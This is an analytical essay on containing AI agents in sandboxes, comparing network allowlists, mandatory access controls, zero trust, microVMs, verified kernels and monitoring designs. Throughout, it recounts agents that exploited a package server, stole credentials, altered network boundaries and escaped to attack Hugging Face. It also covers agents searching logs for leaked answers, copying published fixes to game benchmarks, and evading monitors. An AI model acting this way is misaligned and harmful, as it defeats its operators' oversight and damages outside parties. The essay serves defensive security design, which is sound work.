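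Still, the critics' point is stronger now than it was in 2010. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over the machine that ran OpenAI's package server. A second barrier protects much less against an agent that can turn a published kernel flaw into a working attack, at least on machines that lack the latest updates. The problem persists because the Linux kernel fails Anderson's third condition. It is far too large for anyone to show that it is correct. Virtual machines and formally verified kernels reduce the amount of code that an operator has to trust.

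### A policy that people can maintain

According to travis, critics also complained that writing a 700-line policy was impossible. Defenders answered that it was no harder than writing a 700-line program, and that Linux distributions sometimes supplied a policy.

An SELinux policy with 1,000 types has a million ordered pairs of types, and each pair may need different permissions for files, connections and other objects. Most pairs need no rule, because SELinux denies access by default, and most administrators can use the ready-made policy that comes with their Linux distribution. But a company that runs an unusual or commercial package server may have to write its own policy, then revise it whenever a new version of the server reads a new file or connects to a new port. An administrator under pressure to fix a broken service may add an overly broad rule, or set SELinux to record violations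 without blocking them, and then forget to undo the change.

Eykholt and colleagues found similar trouble in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose code they analysed in February 2026. OpenClaw had separate allowlists for the whole system and for each agent, session and tool, with complicated rules about which list took priority. Users could weaken the protections by mistake, and an audit might miss the error because the policy was valid, even though it was not what the user intended.

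Loscocco and Smalley describe SELinux assertions, which are statements that must hold for a policy to be valid. An administrator could assert that no domain except the package downloader may write to the package store. If a colleague later added a rule that violated this assertion, the policy would fail its check. Assertions protect against careless changes, but somebody has to think of each one beforehand.

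### Use with AI agents

Eykholt and colleagues recommend mandatory controls such as SELinux or AppArmor for every agent system, along with unprivileged accounts and strict outbound filtering. Their penetration tests of two commercial agents suggest why. One agent could run only commands on a fixed list, but the testers bypassed this restriction by using listed commands that could start other programs. The command filter checked the text of a command, whereas a kernel rule would have applied to any resulting program, however the command was worded. The developers had also relied on their company's existing monitoring, which failed to flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

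The tests are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for the remedy. They show what happened without strong isolation, but Eykholt and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with SELinux or AppArmor in place.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses both kinds of control on the platform where it trains and tests its agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this platform, in which a single unit of about 160 machines runs around three million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek added access controls after its agents began to look for answers where they weren't supposed to. Some searched the platform's log files for leaked solutions, and some tried to forge requests to the program that manages each sandbox.

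DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a MAC system for Linux that generally identifies files by their paths instead of by labels. AppArmor profiles restrict which files and local communication channels an agent's processes may use, and they apply even if the agent is root inside its sandbox. Each sandbox also has its own network allowlist, which small programs in the kernel enforce by address, port and protocol. One task might have access to the Python package index but not the JavaScript one, and the list can change between stages of the task.

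The two controls cover different routes. A network filter can't stop an agent from reading a log file on the machine it runs on, and an AppArmor profile for files can't distinguish one package site from another. Huang and colleagues say the controls address only part of the problem. They measured the platform's speed and memory use, but not how many attempts the access controls stopped.

Some of the agents' behaviour exposed the limits described above. After DeepSeek introduced the file restrictions, an agent tried to get round them with a low-level operation that swaps the contents of two files. A rule that protects a particular file is of little use if its contents can be moved to another. The attempt damaged the file system's records and forced it to shut down. In another case, an agent that was not trying to attack anything read a special system file while searching for text across the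 whole machine, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

DeepSeek's AppArmor profiles also confine the agent, whereas the SELinux policy in the package-proxy example confines the service that the agent contacts. Confining the agent does not limit what a permitted service will do for it. DeepSeek's agents used package proxies for the Go programming language to fetch code hosted on GitHub, looking for a finished version of what they had to write. This required no flaw in the proxies, which were working normally.

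## Is the network still the right place to enforce policy?

An operator can't install SELinux on a code host or a public registry, so those connections alone justify having a firewall. Some researchers go further and argue that the network is the natural place to control AI agents, although security engineers have criticised network perimeters for more than thirty years.

### An agent cannot reliably police itself

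Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, make the strongest recent case for the network. Many current defences rely on the agent's own model to follow the rules. A developer may put security instructions in the prompt, for instance, or train the model to respect privacy. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's decisions vary from run to run, and an attacker can influence them by planting text for the agent to read.
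2. If the model applies a security rule, the rule is only as reliable as those decisions.
3. An attacker who has manipulated the agent may therefore have switched off the rule too.
4. Therefore, something outside the agent has to enforce any rule that must always hold.

The OpenAI incident supports this conclusion, even though no attacker had manipulated the agents. One of them leaned towards attacking Hugging Face despite its doubts, whereas the outbound controls blocked a direct connection regardless of the agent's reasoning. Instructions and product software can make such attacks much rarer but cannot rule them out.

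The argument so far shows that control belongs outside the agent, but not that it belongs in the network. A kernel rule is also outside the agent, as is a login check on the service it contacts. Tran and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring the network. A defence built into one agent can't track data once that agent passes it to another agent or service, and a network control can cover agents from different makers without changing them. These are good reasons for controlling traffic between machines in the network, but they don't apply when an agent reads a log file on its own machine, as DeepSeek's agents did. Their proposed design also covers file access and the agent's stored memory, so "network" is a rather loose name for it.

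### Which end of the connection?

The end-to-end argument, a well-known principle of network design that Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984, seems to weigh against enforcing policy in the network. People often shorten it to "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues read it more carefully, as saying that a function belongs at the ends of a connection when only the ends can perform it correctly and completely. For example, only the program that receives a file can confirm that all of it arrived intact, because some errors happen after the network has delivered the data.

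Tran and colleagues treat the agent as the relevant endpoint for stopping leaks. An agent that can be manipulated can't do this job, because it would have to restrain itself. They therefore assign the job to an outside control that sees every outbound connection, and they say this control does the whole job.

That last step goes too far, because the company controls only one end of a connection. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot control what an outside service does with data that has left the company. They suggest pairing the design with trusted external services or extra safeguards, but the dispute is about whether an operator can trust those services.

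The right place for a control depends on which end of the connection it has to restrain, and "endpoint" can mean either end. In Tran and colleagues' version of the end-to-end argument, it means the agent. On an allowlist, a permitted endpoint is the remote service, and they use the word that way elsewhere. An operator can't rely on an agent to block its own leaks, so the network is a better place for that control. But the sandbox's firewall can't make a package server fetch only packages, because the server's onward requests don't pass through it. The server, or another control on the server's own connections, has to enforce that limit.

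### A policy server and a proxy beside each agent

Tran and colleagues build on two earlier designs for company networks. SANE, from 2006, replaced a patchwork of firewalls and access lists with one central server that made every access decision. Its rules were statements such as "host A can reach service B", and the switches enforced the permissions the server issued. Ethane, from 2007, used a central controller to manage simple switches across the whole network. Its designers argued that a policy works only if all traffic passes through a point that enforces it, which is complete mediation applied to a network.

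In the version for agents, a policy server (the "control plane") holds the company's rules where the agents cannot reach them. Beside each agent runs a "sidecar", a proxy that intercepts whatever the agent tries to do outside itself. Suppose that an agent wants to send a customer's address to a delivery company:

1. The sidecar's gateway stops the request before it leaves.
2. A classifier decides whether fixed rules can settle the matter, given the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk.
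3. If they can, a rules engine checks the request against access lists, tool permissions and rate limits. If they can't, a second engine considers the context, including the user's intent, the current task and what the agent has done recently.
4. The gateway allows the request, removes some of the data, refuses it or asks a person, and then records the decision.

The policy server sends out the rules in advance and takes no part in individual decisions. By default, an agent is not allowed to send anything. Each task gives it narrow permissions that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. The operator can withdraw these permissions.

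Tran and colleagues include the second engine because, as they concede, connection rules can't stop an agent from sharing too much with an approved destination. Their example is medical information, which is appropriate in a health application but not when sent to a restaurant-booking service. A firewall that permits the booking service will pass a reservation whether or not it includes a diagnosis. The context engine would check whether the flow of information fits the norms of its setting, an approach based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as "contextual integrity".

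This concession narrows the case for network enforcement. The firmest guarantees come from the design's fixed rules, which can't recognise oversharing. The context engine might, but some of its information comes from the agent, and Tran and colleagues accept that an attacker could manipulate that information to get a bad request approved. Their design also lets the company use models for this evaluation, which could bring back some of the unreliability they wanted to avoid. They offer the design as a reference for further research and report no tests of it.

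Oversharing is a different problem from a flaw in the service. An agent may send a diagnosis to a booking service that is working perfectly. An agent that exploits a package server may send no private data, so a filter that looks for private data would not stop it.

### Cheswick's soft interior

Criticism of perimeters is almost as old as firewalls. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes how AT&T connected its internal network to the internet. For two years the only official link was a machine named arpa, which passed mail and a few other services but did not forward ordinary traffic. Arpa kept out the 1988 internet worm because it ran neither of the two programs the worm exploited.

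Cheswick was not reassured, and called the arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". AT&T also had a second, unguarded link, and escaped infection through it only because the few outside machines with a record of it went down before the worm could cross. The machine arpa was allowed to open mail connections to internal machines, and those machines could connect back to it. If the worm had infected arpa, it could have spread inwards using only permitted connections. A sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs at about that time found known security holes in more than 300.

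The replacement used two machines. The outer one faced the internet, and Cheswick stored nothing secret on it because he assumed that someone might take it over. It could reach the company only through a private link to an inner machine. The inner machine let it deliver mail to approved machines, forward logins that passed a challenge, and write to a log. Cheswick wanted the internal machines to stay safe even if an intruder became root on the outer machine and ran a new kernel. He still enforced policy in the network, but he no longer assumed that the permitted machine would follow it.

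Bell Labs distrusted outsiders but gave insiders a program that would connect to internet addresses for them. Cheswick admitted that insiders could easily bring in malicious software, and his best defence was to keep scanning internal machines for security holes. A sandbox operator distrusts the AI system inside it, so a service that will connect to any address on request is about the worst thing to put on the allowlist.

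### From the Jericho Forum to zero trust

The Jericho Forum, a group that promoted "de-perimeterisation", turned this kind of criticism into a programme. Its "commandments" of May 2007 said that central protection was becoming less effective and that individual systems and data would need their own protection, though boundary firewalls might still provide basic protection. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes the Forum as a temporary organisation set up in 2003 to announce a new way of thinking about security. When it closed ten years later, Dobson and Hietala (2013) declared its mission accomplished and called de-perimeterisation an established fact.

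Google had meanwhile begun to rebuild its own network on similar principles. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares the usual company network to a castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can easily reach everything inside. Under Google's new system, a laptop gained no privileges from being in a Google building. Every request to an internal application went through a proxy that checked the user, the device and the rules for that application. For instance, viewing an entry in the bug tracker might require less trust than changing one.

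Google still used network controls to do this. The access proxy is one, and a strictly managed access list separated employees' devices from the rest of Google's network. Google also tested the restrictions before relying on them. Software on each device first recorded which traffic the new rules would have blocked. It began to block that traffic only on devices where more than 99.99% of traffic had complied over 30 days.

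*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guidance on zero trust, calls perimeter security insufficient because an attacker who gets past the perimeter can move around unhindered. Under zero trust, a request gains no trust from its network location, and the system checks the requester before allowing access to each resource.

Rose and colleagues' term "implicit trust zone" describes the weakness of an allowlist well. It means the area behind an enforcement point, where everything is trusted equally. They compare it to the area near an airport's gates, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint. An enforcement point can't apply policy to anything that has already passed it, so Rose and colleagues advise making the zone as small as possible. At OpenAI, the zone behind the sandbox's filter contained a package server with a route to the whole internet.

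### A disagreement about sufficiency

These positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. Tran and colleagues list zero trust among the ideas they borrow. The Jericho Forum left a role for boundary firewalls, Google kept its access list, and Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security. The critics argue only that a firewall is not enough, and Tran and colleagues agree with them at least about oversharing.

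Google put the check in front of the application, while Tran and colleagues mainly put it beside the agent, though they allow other positions. A check in front of a service can protect it from every client, but an agent's operator can't put one in front of a public registry and can control that connection only from the agent's side.

The operator of an internal package server can enforce policy at the network and also apply zero trust. Zero trust would have ruled out OpenAI's shared login, but it probably would not have prevented the whole escape. A correctly identified sandbox can still send a request that triggers a flaw in the server, so the operator would also need to check the server's own connections.

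### What restrictions cost an agent

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents respond when a policy blocks them and measured how much work they lose to security restrictions. It tested 12 models, each with a program that lets it act as an agent, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Each model tried each task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for about 9,600 runs in all.

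| Level | Network | Files | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Open | Writable | Root |
| Non-root | Open | No added limits | Ordinary user |
| NIST-derived high | 205 permitted domains | Read-only outside a small set of folders | Ordinary user with no way to gain more |

The agents received no warning of the restrictions and saw only an ordinary error when a restriction blocked them. Before each run, automatic probes tried to break every restriction, and the researchers discarded the attempt if a required probe failed. Probes like these would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations.

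Davidovich and colleagues adapted their allowlist from the default for the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 205 endpoints in the earlier risk calculation come from this list. That count is rough, because a dozen of the entries belong to GitHub while a single entry admits every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where Amazon hosts its cloud services.

Every model did worse under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5 lost the least success, 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most, 18.3 points, while its costs rose by 21%. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the policy forbade. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

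| Level | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Gave a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| NIST-derived high | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the fall in success on these tasks came from removing root privileges, before any allowlist applied. The strictest level lowered success by another 1.8 points, but it added limits on files and privileges along with the allowlist, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The allowlist's own effect was probably small, which is encouraging for operators who want to use one, although it partly reflects how much this list permitted.

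Agents hit the network limit more often than any other. Among 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy, 500 included a refused connection, 283 a refused use of privileges, and 158 a refused file operation. Agents also kept trying, averaging 10.5 refusals in each run that hit the network limit. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and traced 97% of the cost increase to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Trying another route is useful when that route is legitimate, but OpenAI's agents did the same when they turned from a blocked connection to the package server.

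The researchers' own workarounds show that the allowlist controlled which machines an agent could contact far better than it controlled what the agent could obtain. One task needed a model from Hugging Face's website, which was not on the list. The researchers showed that an agent could still solve the task by downloading identical files from an old Hugging Face store on amazonaws.com. For another task, they found the model's files copied to GitHub. The official solutions needed 21 domains that the list excluded, yet the network limit by itself made only one task impossible.

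Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not their effectiveness as security. They did not put a compromised service behind any of the 205 domains or test whether an agent that took over a permitted service could use it to get past the allowlist.

### Closing off known answers

Restrictions can also stop agents from cheating on tests. In SWE-bench Pro, agents must fix real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the answer is often online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the project's version history, which came with the code.

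Cursor then closed both channels by replacing the version history with a single starting entry and blocking all network access except a proxy to listed package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports the same results and uses similar controls.

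Nobody can tell how much of the 14.1-point drop was due to the network, because Cursor closed both channels together. The audit suggests that Opus used the web more than the history, but it doesn't show how much Opus needed either one. According to the auditor, 63% of Opus's successful runs had retrieved the fix, which corresponds to about 55 of its 87.1 points. The score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those bugs without looking them up. Blocking the web also removed legitimate help, such as documentation, which may account for part of the drop.

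A smaller test by Liu and colleagues suggests that the balance between the channels varies. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro for 60 trials with both channels open and 60 with both closed. It solved 39 with them open and 30 with them closed, though chance could explain part of the gap. An audit found cheating in 19 of the open trials. The model took the fix's identifier from the version history in 17 of them and fetched source code over the network in 7, so it did both in at least 5.

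A firewall could not have blocked the more popular route, because the history was already inside the sandbox. In a separate training run with the history left in place, the share of attempts in which the model looked ahead in it rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, because looking ahead earned more reward.

Liu and colleagues warn that "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment", because an agent can remove the settings that direct its programs to a proxy. Cursor's proxy also gave agents access to public package registries, and Liu and colleagues let their sandboxes use an authenticated package proxy. Agents can get answers through such a service even when it works normally, as DeepSeek's agents did when they fetched finished code through Go package proxies. Neither team tested what an agent could reach by exploiting the package service, as OpenAI's agents did to get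 online.

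## Which designs hold when a permitted service is compromised?

Suppose an agent has to install software packages, and an intruder in its sandbox has taken full control of the service that supplies them. The sandbox's firewall still works perfectly. How far the intruder gets now depends on how the operator supplies the packages.

### Five ways to supply packages

| Design | What the intruder can still reach | What must fail next | Cost in usefulness |
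|---|---|---|---|
| Shared proxy with internet access | The public internet, the registry keys, and every workload that installs from the proxy | Nothing | Very low: agents get any package at once |
| Separate proxy and credential for each workload | Whatever that proxy may contact, and one workload's packages and key | For other workloads, the separation between proxies; for the internet, nothing unless a second firewall limits the proxy | More servers to run and update |
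| Read-only mirror with no onward route | Other sandboxes that install from the mirror | The rule that blocks the mirror's connections, or a client's check on its packages | Only packages that someone has already copied |
| Packages loaded before the run | Nothing, because the sandbox contacts no package service | The sandbox or its firewall | The agent can't install anything unforeseen |
| One-way transfer through a data diode | Machines on the receiving side | Some other, two-way connection | As for the mirror, plus special hardware and slower updates |

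OpenAI used the first design until July. Giving each workload its own proxy and login would have kept agents from leaving notes for agents in other workloads, and OpenAI could have identified which workload sent each request from the logs. But agents could still have reached the internet through a private proxy that may contact any address, so the operator also has to limit each proxy to the registries its workload needs.

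The operator must also decide what counts as a workload. If all the agents taking one test share a proxy, they can still pass messages to each other through it. One proxy per sandbox would prevent that, and deleting the proxy along with the sandbox would remove anything an intruder had left on it. On a platform as large as DeepSeek's, this would mean about three million proxies a day.

A read-only mirror holds a fixed copy of approved packages. The host machine can enforce this by attaching the package disk in a mode that forbids writing. A server setting that refuses uploads is not enough, because an intruder who controls the server can change it. The intruder could still alter packages in memory on their way to other sandboxes, so each client should check what it receives against a fingerprint obtained separately, such as from the sandbox's starting image. Replacing the whole disk with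 a newer one updates the mirror without giving it the onward route it would need to fetch updates itself.

Loading packages before the run leaves the agent no live package service to attack, but it moves the risk to the machine that prepares the sandbox. If that machine installs from a compromised service, a malicious package may be in the sandbox from the start. The package could corrupt the agent's work or test results, but it could not send data out through a package service.

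A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, typically with a light source at one end, a sensor at the other and no return path. Ordinary downloads don't work across it because they need traffic in both directions. Instead, a program on the outside has to push files through, usually with extra data to repair errors, since the receiver can't report missing pieces. An intruder who controls the receiving server can't send anything back through the link, whatever commands they run. An intruder on the sending side could push altered packages in but would get no response.

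The diode protects only the link it sits on. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers needs a two-way connection at every step, and someone has to collect the agent's results. To secure those routes too, the operator would have to run the model on the isolated side and bring the results out by a separate, inspected path. An AI company could do that with its own model, but most of its customers could not.

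Loading the packages beforehand seems clearly best for a test with a fixed list of tasks. A mirror suits open-ended programming better, because an agent often doesn't know which library it needs until partway through the job.

### Virtual machines around the agent and the service

Once compromising the package service gives an intruder no further access, the intruder has more reason to attack the sandbox itself. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose everything on that machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that gives each sandbox its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to break the hypervisor or one of the few simulated devices that connect the sandbox to the host. According to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, Amazon and the sandbox companies E2B and Vercel isolate customers' code with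 microVMs.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break out of containers. Each of the 18 tasks contained a known kind of weakness, such as a careless setting or an unpatched kernel. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so an escape would do no harm. The first models tested never solved the hardest tasks. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview, with 40 times the token budget, solved every task at least once.

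The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that a carefully configured and updated container would fail. They still advise developers to treat plain Docker containers as insufficient, and cite NCSC advice that a hypervisor should be the minimum, with a container inside it.

Agents can sometimes defeat a hypervisor too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent escaped a virtual machine by combining several flaws, three of them previously unknown. AppArmor had stopped one of its earlier attempts.

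OpenAI's engineers knew the case for microVMs before the Hugging Face intrusion. The technology news site The Stack reports that on July 1 one of them, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that microVMs make an escape much harder, though not impossible. But an agent in a microVM could have contacted the package server just as easily, because a virtual machine does not filter what an agent sends to a permitted host. This is one reason Red Hat (2026) tested a sandbox with its own network policy inside a microVM.

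The package server needs isolation as much as the agent does. If OpenAI's package server had run on a dedicated machine with no credentials for the research cluster, the agents that took over that machine on July 19 would have gained much less.

### A network control that the workload cannot alter

A second firewall should limit the package service's own connections. That firewall's rules can't be on the service's machine or depend on credentials the service can read. On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to change the boundary of OpenAI's network and create new public entry points into it, without having to break a firewall.

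*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes hardware protection for such a control. The design puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The agent's machine has no network card or disk, only a connection and a file system that the supervisor's machine provides. The supervisor checks each request against the policy, adds any credentials and keeps the log. Processor features protect both machines' memory, even from the host computer's operating system. An agent that takes over its own kernel therefore still has to send everything through the supervisor.

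The design also protects its logs. The supervisor sends log entries to an outside ledger that accepts additions but not changes, and it holds each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has confirmed the entry. An intruder who later takes over the supervisor can't alter earlier entries without detection.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the slowdown on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. The average task took 85.7 seconds with an ordinary supervisor, 91.4 seconds with the separate machine, and 95.0 seconds with both the separate machine and the ledger. Large transfers between the two machines were less than half as fast as within one machine, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. The prototype ran on a development board that approximates the intended hardware, so the figures are provisional.

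Airlock does not guarantee protection against the misuse of permitted remote services. If the policy allows access to a package proxy, an agent can still attack the proxy. Airlock would help more if the operator also put the proxy in the supervised position, so that a separate machine controlled every connection the proxy made.

### Keys outside the machines that use them

The operator can keep a private registry's key in a small separate program instead of on the package service, where an intruder can copy it. The service sends its request without the key, and the program checks the destination, adds the key and passes the request on. An intruder can then misuse the key only through that program, and only until the operator closes the connection.

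*Tracekit Box* (2026) applies this idea to agents. It runs each job in its own microVM and keeps the agent's credentials outside, but still lets the agent use them. Its designers say that, to their knowledge, no other agent sandbox they reviewed does this and also records its access decisions in a form outsiders can verify.

Keeping a key in a separate program prevents theft more reliably than misuse. If the key permits package uploads, an intruder who can't read it can still ask the program to upload a package, which is the confused-deputy problem again. The key should therefore permit only downloads. OpenAI's shared login allowed uploads, and hiding the password from agents would not have removed that permission.

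### Small and verified components

All these barriers depend on software that may have flaws. One response is to make the critical part small enough to check thoroughly, as Anderson's third condition requires. The program that adds a registry key might need a few hundred lines of code, far fewer than a full package server.

The kernel can be small too. seL4 is a microkernel, which only separates programs and controls how they communicate. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Unlike testing, the proof covers every possible input, within its assumptions. An operator could use seL4 to keep a package server apart from the program that holds its keys. An intruder in the server could not then reach that program through a flaw in the proved parts of the kernel.

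seL4's proof doesn't cover the package server, which could be as faulty as before. It also can't correct a bad design. If the operator permits the server to contact the internet, seL4 will allow the connection.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the proof takes for granted. The hardware must work correctly, and so must about 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version. The proof begins after the kernel has started, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. A separate proof that secrets don't leak covers the kernel's storage but not timing, so two programs might still communicate by measuring each other's delays. This is one of the covert channels that Lampson described.

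The assumption about devices matters most for a network service. Many devices, including most network cards, can write directly to the computer's memory. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, and seL4's developers say that their drivers must be verified for the proof to apply. A package server needs a network card, so its operator has to satisfy this assumption before relying on the proof.

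### Detection that leads to a shutdown

Prevention may fail, so the operator also needs to notice an intrusion and stop it. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on June 27 but let the run continue. An alert protects other systems only if someone has the authority to act on it and a reason to act quickly.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which read the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity. If the activity appears to violate a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing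 power as the model use it covers.

In the July 19 incident, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents had stolen credentials and were reading secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. Under this rule, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours earlier. This assumes that staff would have given the alert the highest priority, even though it came from a different monitoring tool and its meaning was unclear at first.

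OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the agents reached the internet three days before the breach, so the alert could still have come after they had internet access.

The pause has to cover everything the intruder controls. Stopping the agent doesn't stop a program it left running on a package server. Revoking the agent's login may not help either if agents have stolen the key that signs logins, as happened at OpenAI. A complete shutdown would disconnect the server, replace its signing key and end the agents' runs.

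Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely to break security rules, but an operator shouldn't assume that a monitor will catch an agent that is trying to avoid it.

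### Dependencies that make layers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is justified only if the layers fail independently, and a system diagram may not show what they share.

The kernel is the most obvious shared dependency. An intruder who controls a machine's kernel can remove the container, SELinux policy and packet filter running on it, so the three are not separate barriers. Moving the packet filter to another machine makes it a separate barrier.

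Defenses on different machines can be compromised together if their credentials are stored in one place. The secrets that agents read from one cloud store on July 19 included master keys for the package server they were attacking and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the sensor credentials to disable anything, but a single theft put both the server and the monitoring tool at risk.

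Administrative systems create a similar link. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, one control system manages the workloads, their permissions and often their network rules. An intruder with full control of that system could weaken all of these and perhaps block the emergency shutdown.

If the second firewall installs its updates from the same package server as the agents, an intruder on that server could send the firewall altered software. The defensive machines need a separate source of updates, or at least updates with signatures that the server can't forge.

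An AI monitor may share weaknesses with the agent it watches. If one company trains both models in similar ways, both may misunderstand the same situation, or the monitor may accept a justification that the agent found convincing. A fixed rule that stops a run after any connection to a decoy server would not depend on either model's judgement.

An operator can find such links by assuming that an intruder controls each component in turn and listing every layer that would stop working. If one compromised component disables two layers, the design has one fewer barrier than it appears to have.

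### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI began changing its research platform while responding to the July 19 alert. It first denied all outbound access, then reviewed workloads individually to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, gave a second reason for stricter controls: the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

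The aim it stated on August 18 is close to the standard applied to the package designs above. The compromise of one workload or supporting service should not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but much of the text under that heading describes work in progress. Together the two documents give this picture of late August:

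| Area | In place | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | A microVM for every workload on the research container platform | Moving paused workloads into the new environments |
| Shared services | Artifactory removed; private links to WebCache deleted | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still reach |
| Network | A technical ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads; controls against new public entry points | Narrowing outbound access across all research clusters |
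| Monitoring | Required in training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | More sensors on host machines, decoys, and a common minimum for all research environments |
| Shutdown | Staff expected to pause work if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Tools to halt evaluations across the company; automatic termination if nobody responds |
| Security testing | Existing reviews and attack exercises | Continuous attacks on the environment by OpenAI's own models |

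High-risk workloads have two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on July 19. OpenAI also extended its isolation requirement to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output, which could include a package server.

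Part of the design still depends on a permitted service, a cached internet-access service that high-risk workloads may contact when a particular job requires it. With special approval, other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages. If one server handles both cached and live requests, it needs an internet connection. The ban on indirect access for high-risk workloads would then depend on that server blocking their live requests, or on another control behind it. It would be safer to use separate servers and give the one for high-risk workloads no onward route. OpenAI's plan does not specify which arrangement it chose or how agents now get their packages.

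The changes delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and on August 18 many workloads were still waiting to move. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large training run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### Did the sandbox need a live package service?

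Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for supplying packages. Keirstead argued that the agent should ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. Keirstead added that in high-security tests, the environment commonly sits behind a hardware data diode.

This criticism applies strongly to ExploitGym, because its tasks are fixed and OpenAI could have prepared most of the packages in advance. An agent that needed another package could have waited or failed the task.

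This approach is less convincing for ordinary training, where huge numbers of agents may need packages that nobody predicted, and people could not review every request. Another AI agent could, but it would need access to the internet or a package store, and the messages it read from the untrusted agent could contain planted instructions. A simple program that accepts only a package name and version from an approved list would be safer, although it would refuse anything unusual.

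*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) reaches a similar position in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes systems. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. Code that the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, which normally has no outside network access and no login for the cluster. The sandbox starts from an approved image, identified by its fingerprint, which can include preinstalled packages. If a task needs the internet, the request goes through an inspecting proxy and requires approval.

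The agent itself may contact a name server, a model and a gateway. Behind the gateway are tool servers, which hold the credentials and carry out approved actions. Suppose that planted text persuades the agent to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing its number of running copies to zero:

1. The gateway reads the arguments of the request and refuses a value of zero.
2. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, a separate rule in the Kubernetes control system refuses the same change.
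3. The refused requests raise an alert, and an operator can use a rehearsed "kill switch" to revoke the agent's identity, stop it and cut its network access.

The second check is valuable because it doesn't rely on the gateway. But in Podala Narasimha's threat model, the gateway and the control system are trusted, so the model does not fully cover the case where an intruder takes over a permitted service. A compromised gateway could still request any action that the later rules allow. The sample network policy also lets the agent look up any hostname, and those lookups could carry data out even though direct connections are limited.

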